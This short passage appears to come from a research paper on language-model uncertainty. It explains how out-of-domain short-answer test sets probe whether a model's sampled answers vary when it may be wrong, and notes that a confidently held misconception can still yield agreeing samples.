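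All four test sets contain short-answer questions, so the "out of domain" sets differ mainly in where their questions come from. On a new question, the model no longer has a known answer to guide it, so it can vary its answers only if it has learned to detect when it may be wrong. If it assigns a misconception as high a probability as it would a fact, its samples could still all agree.
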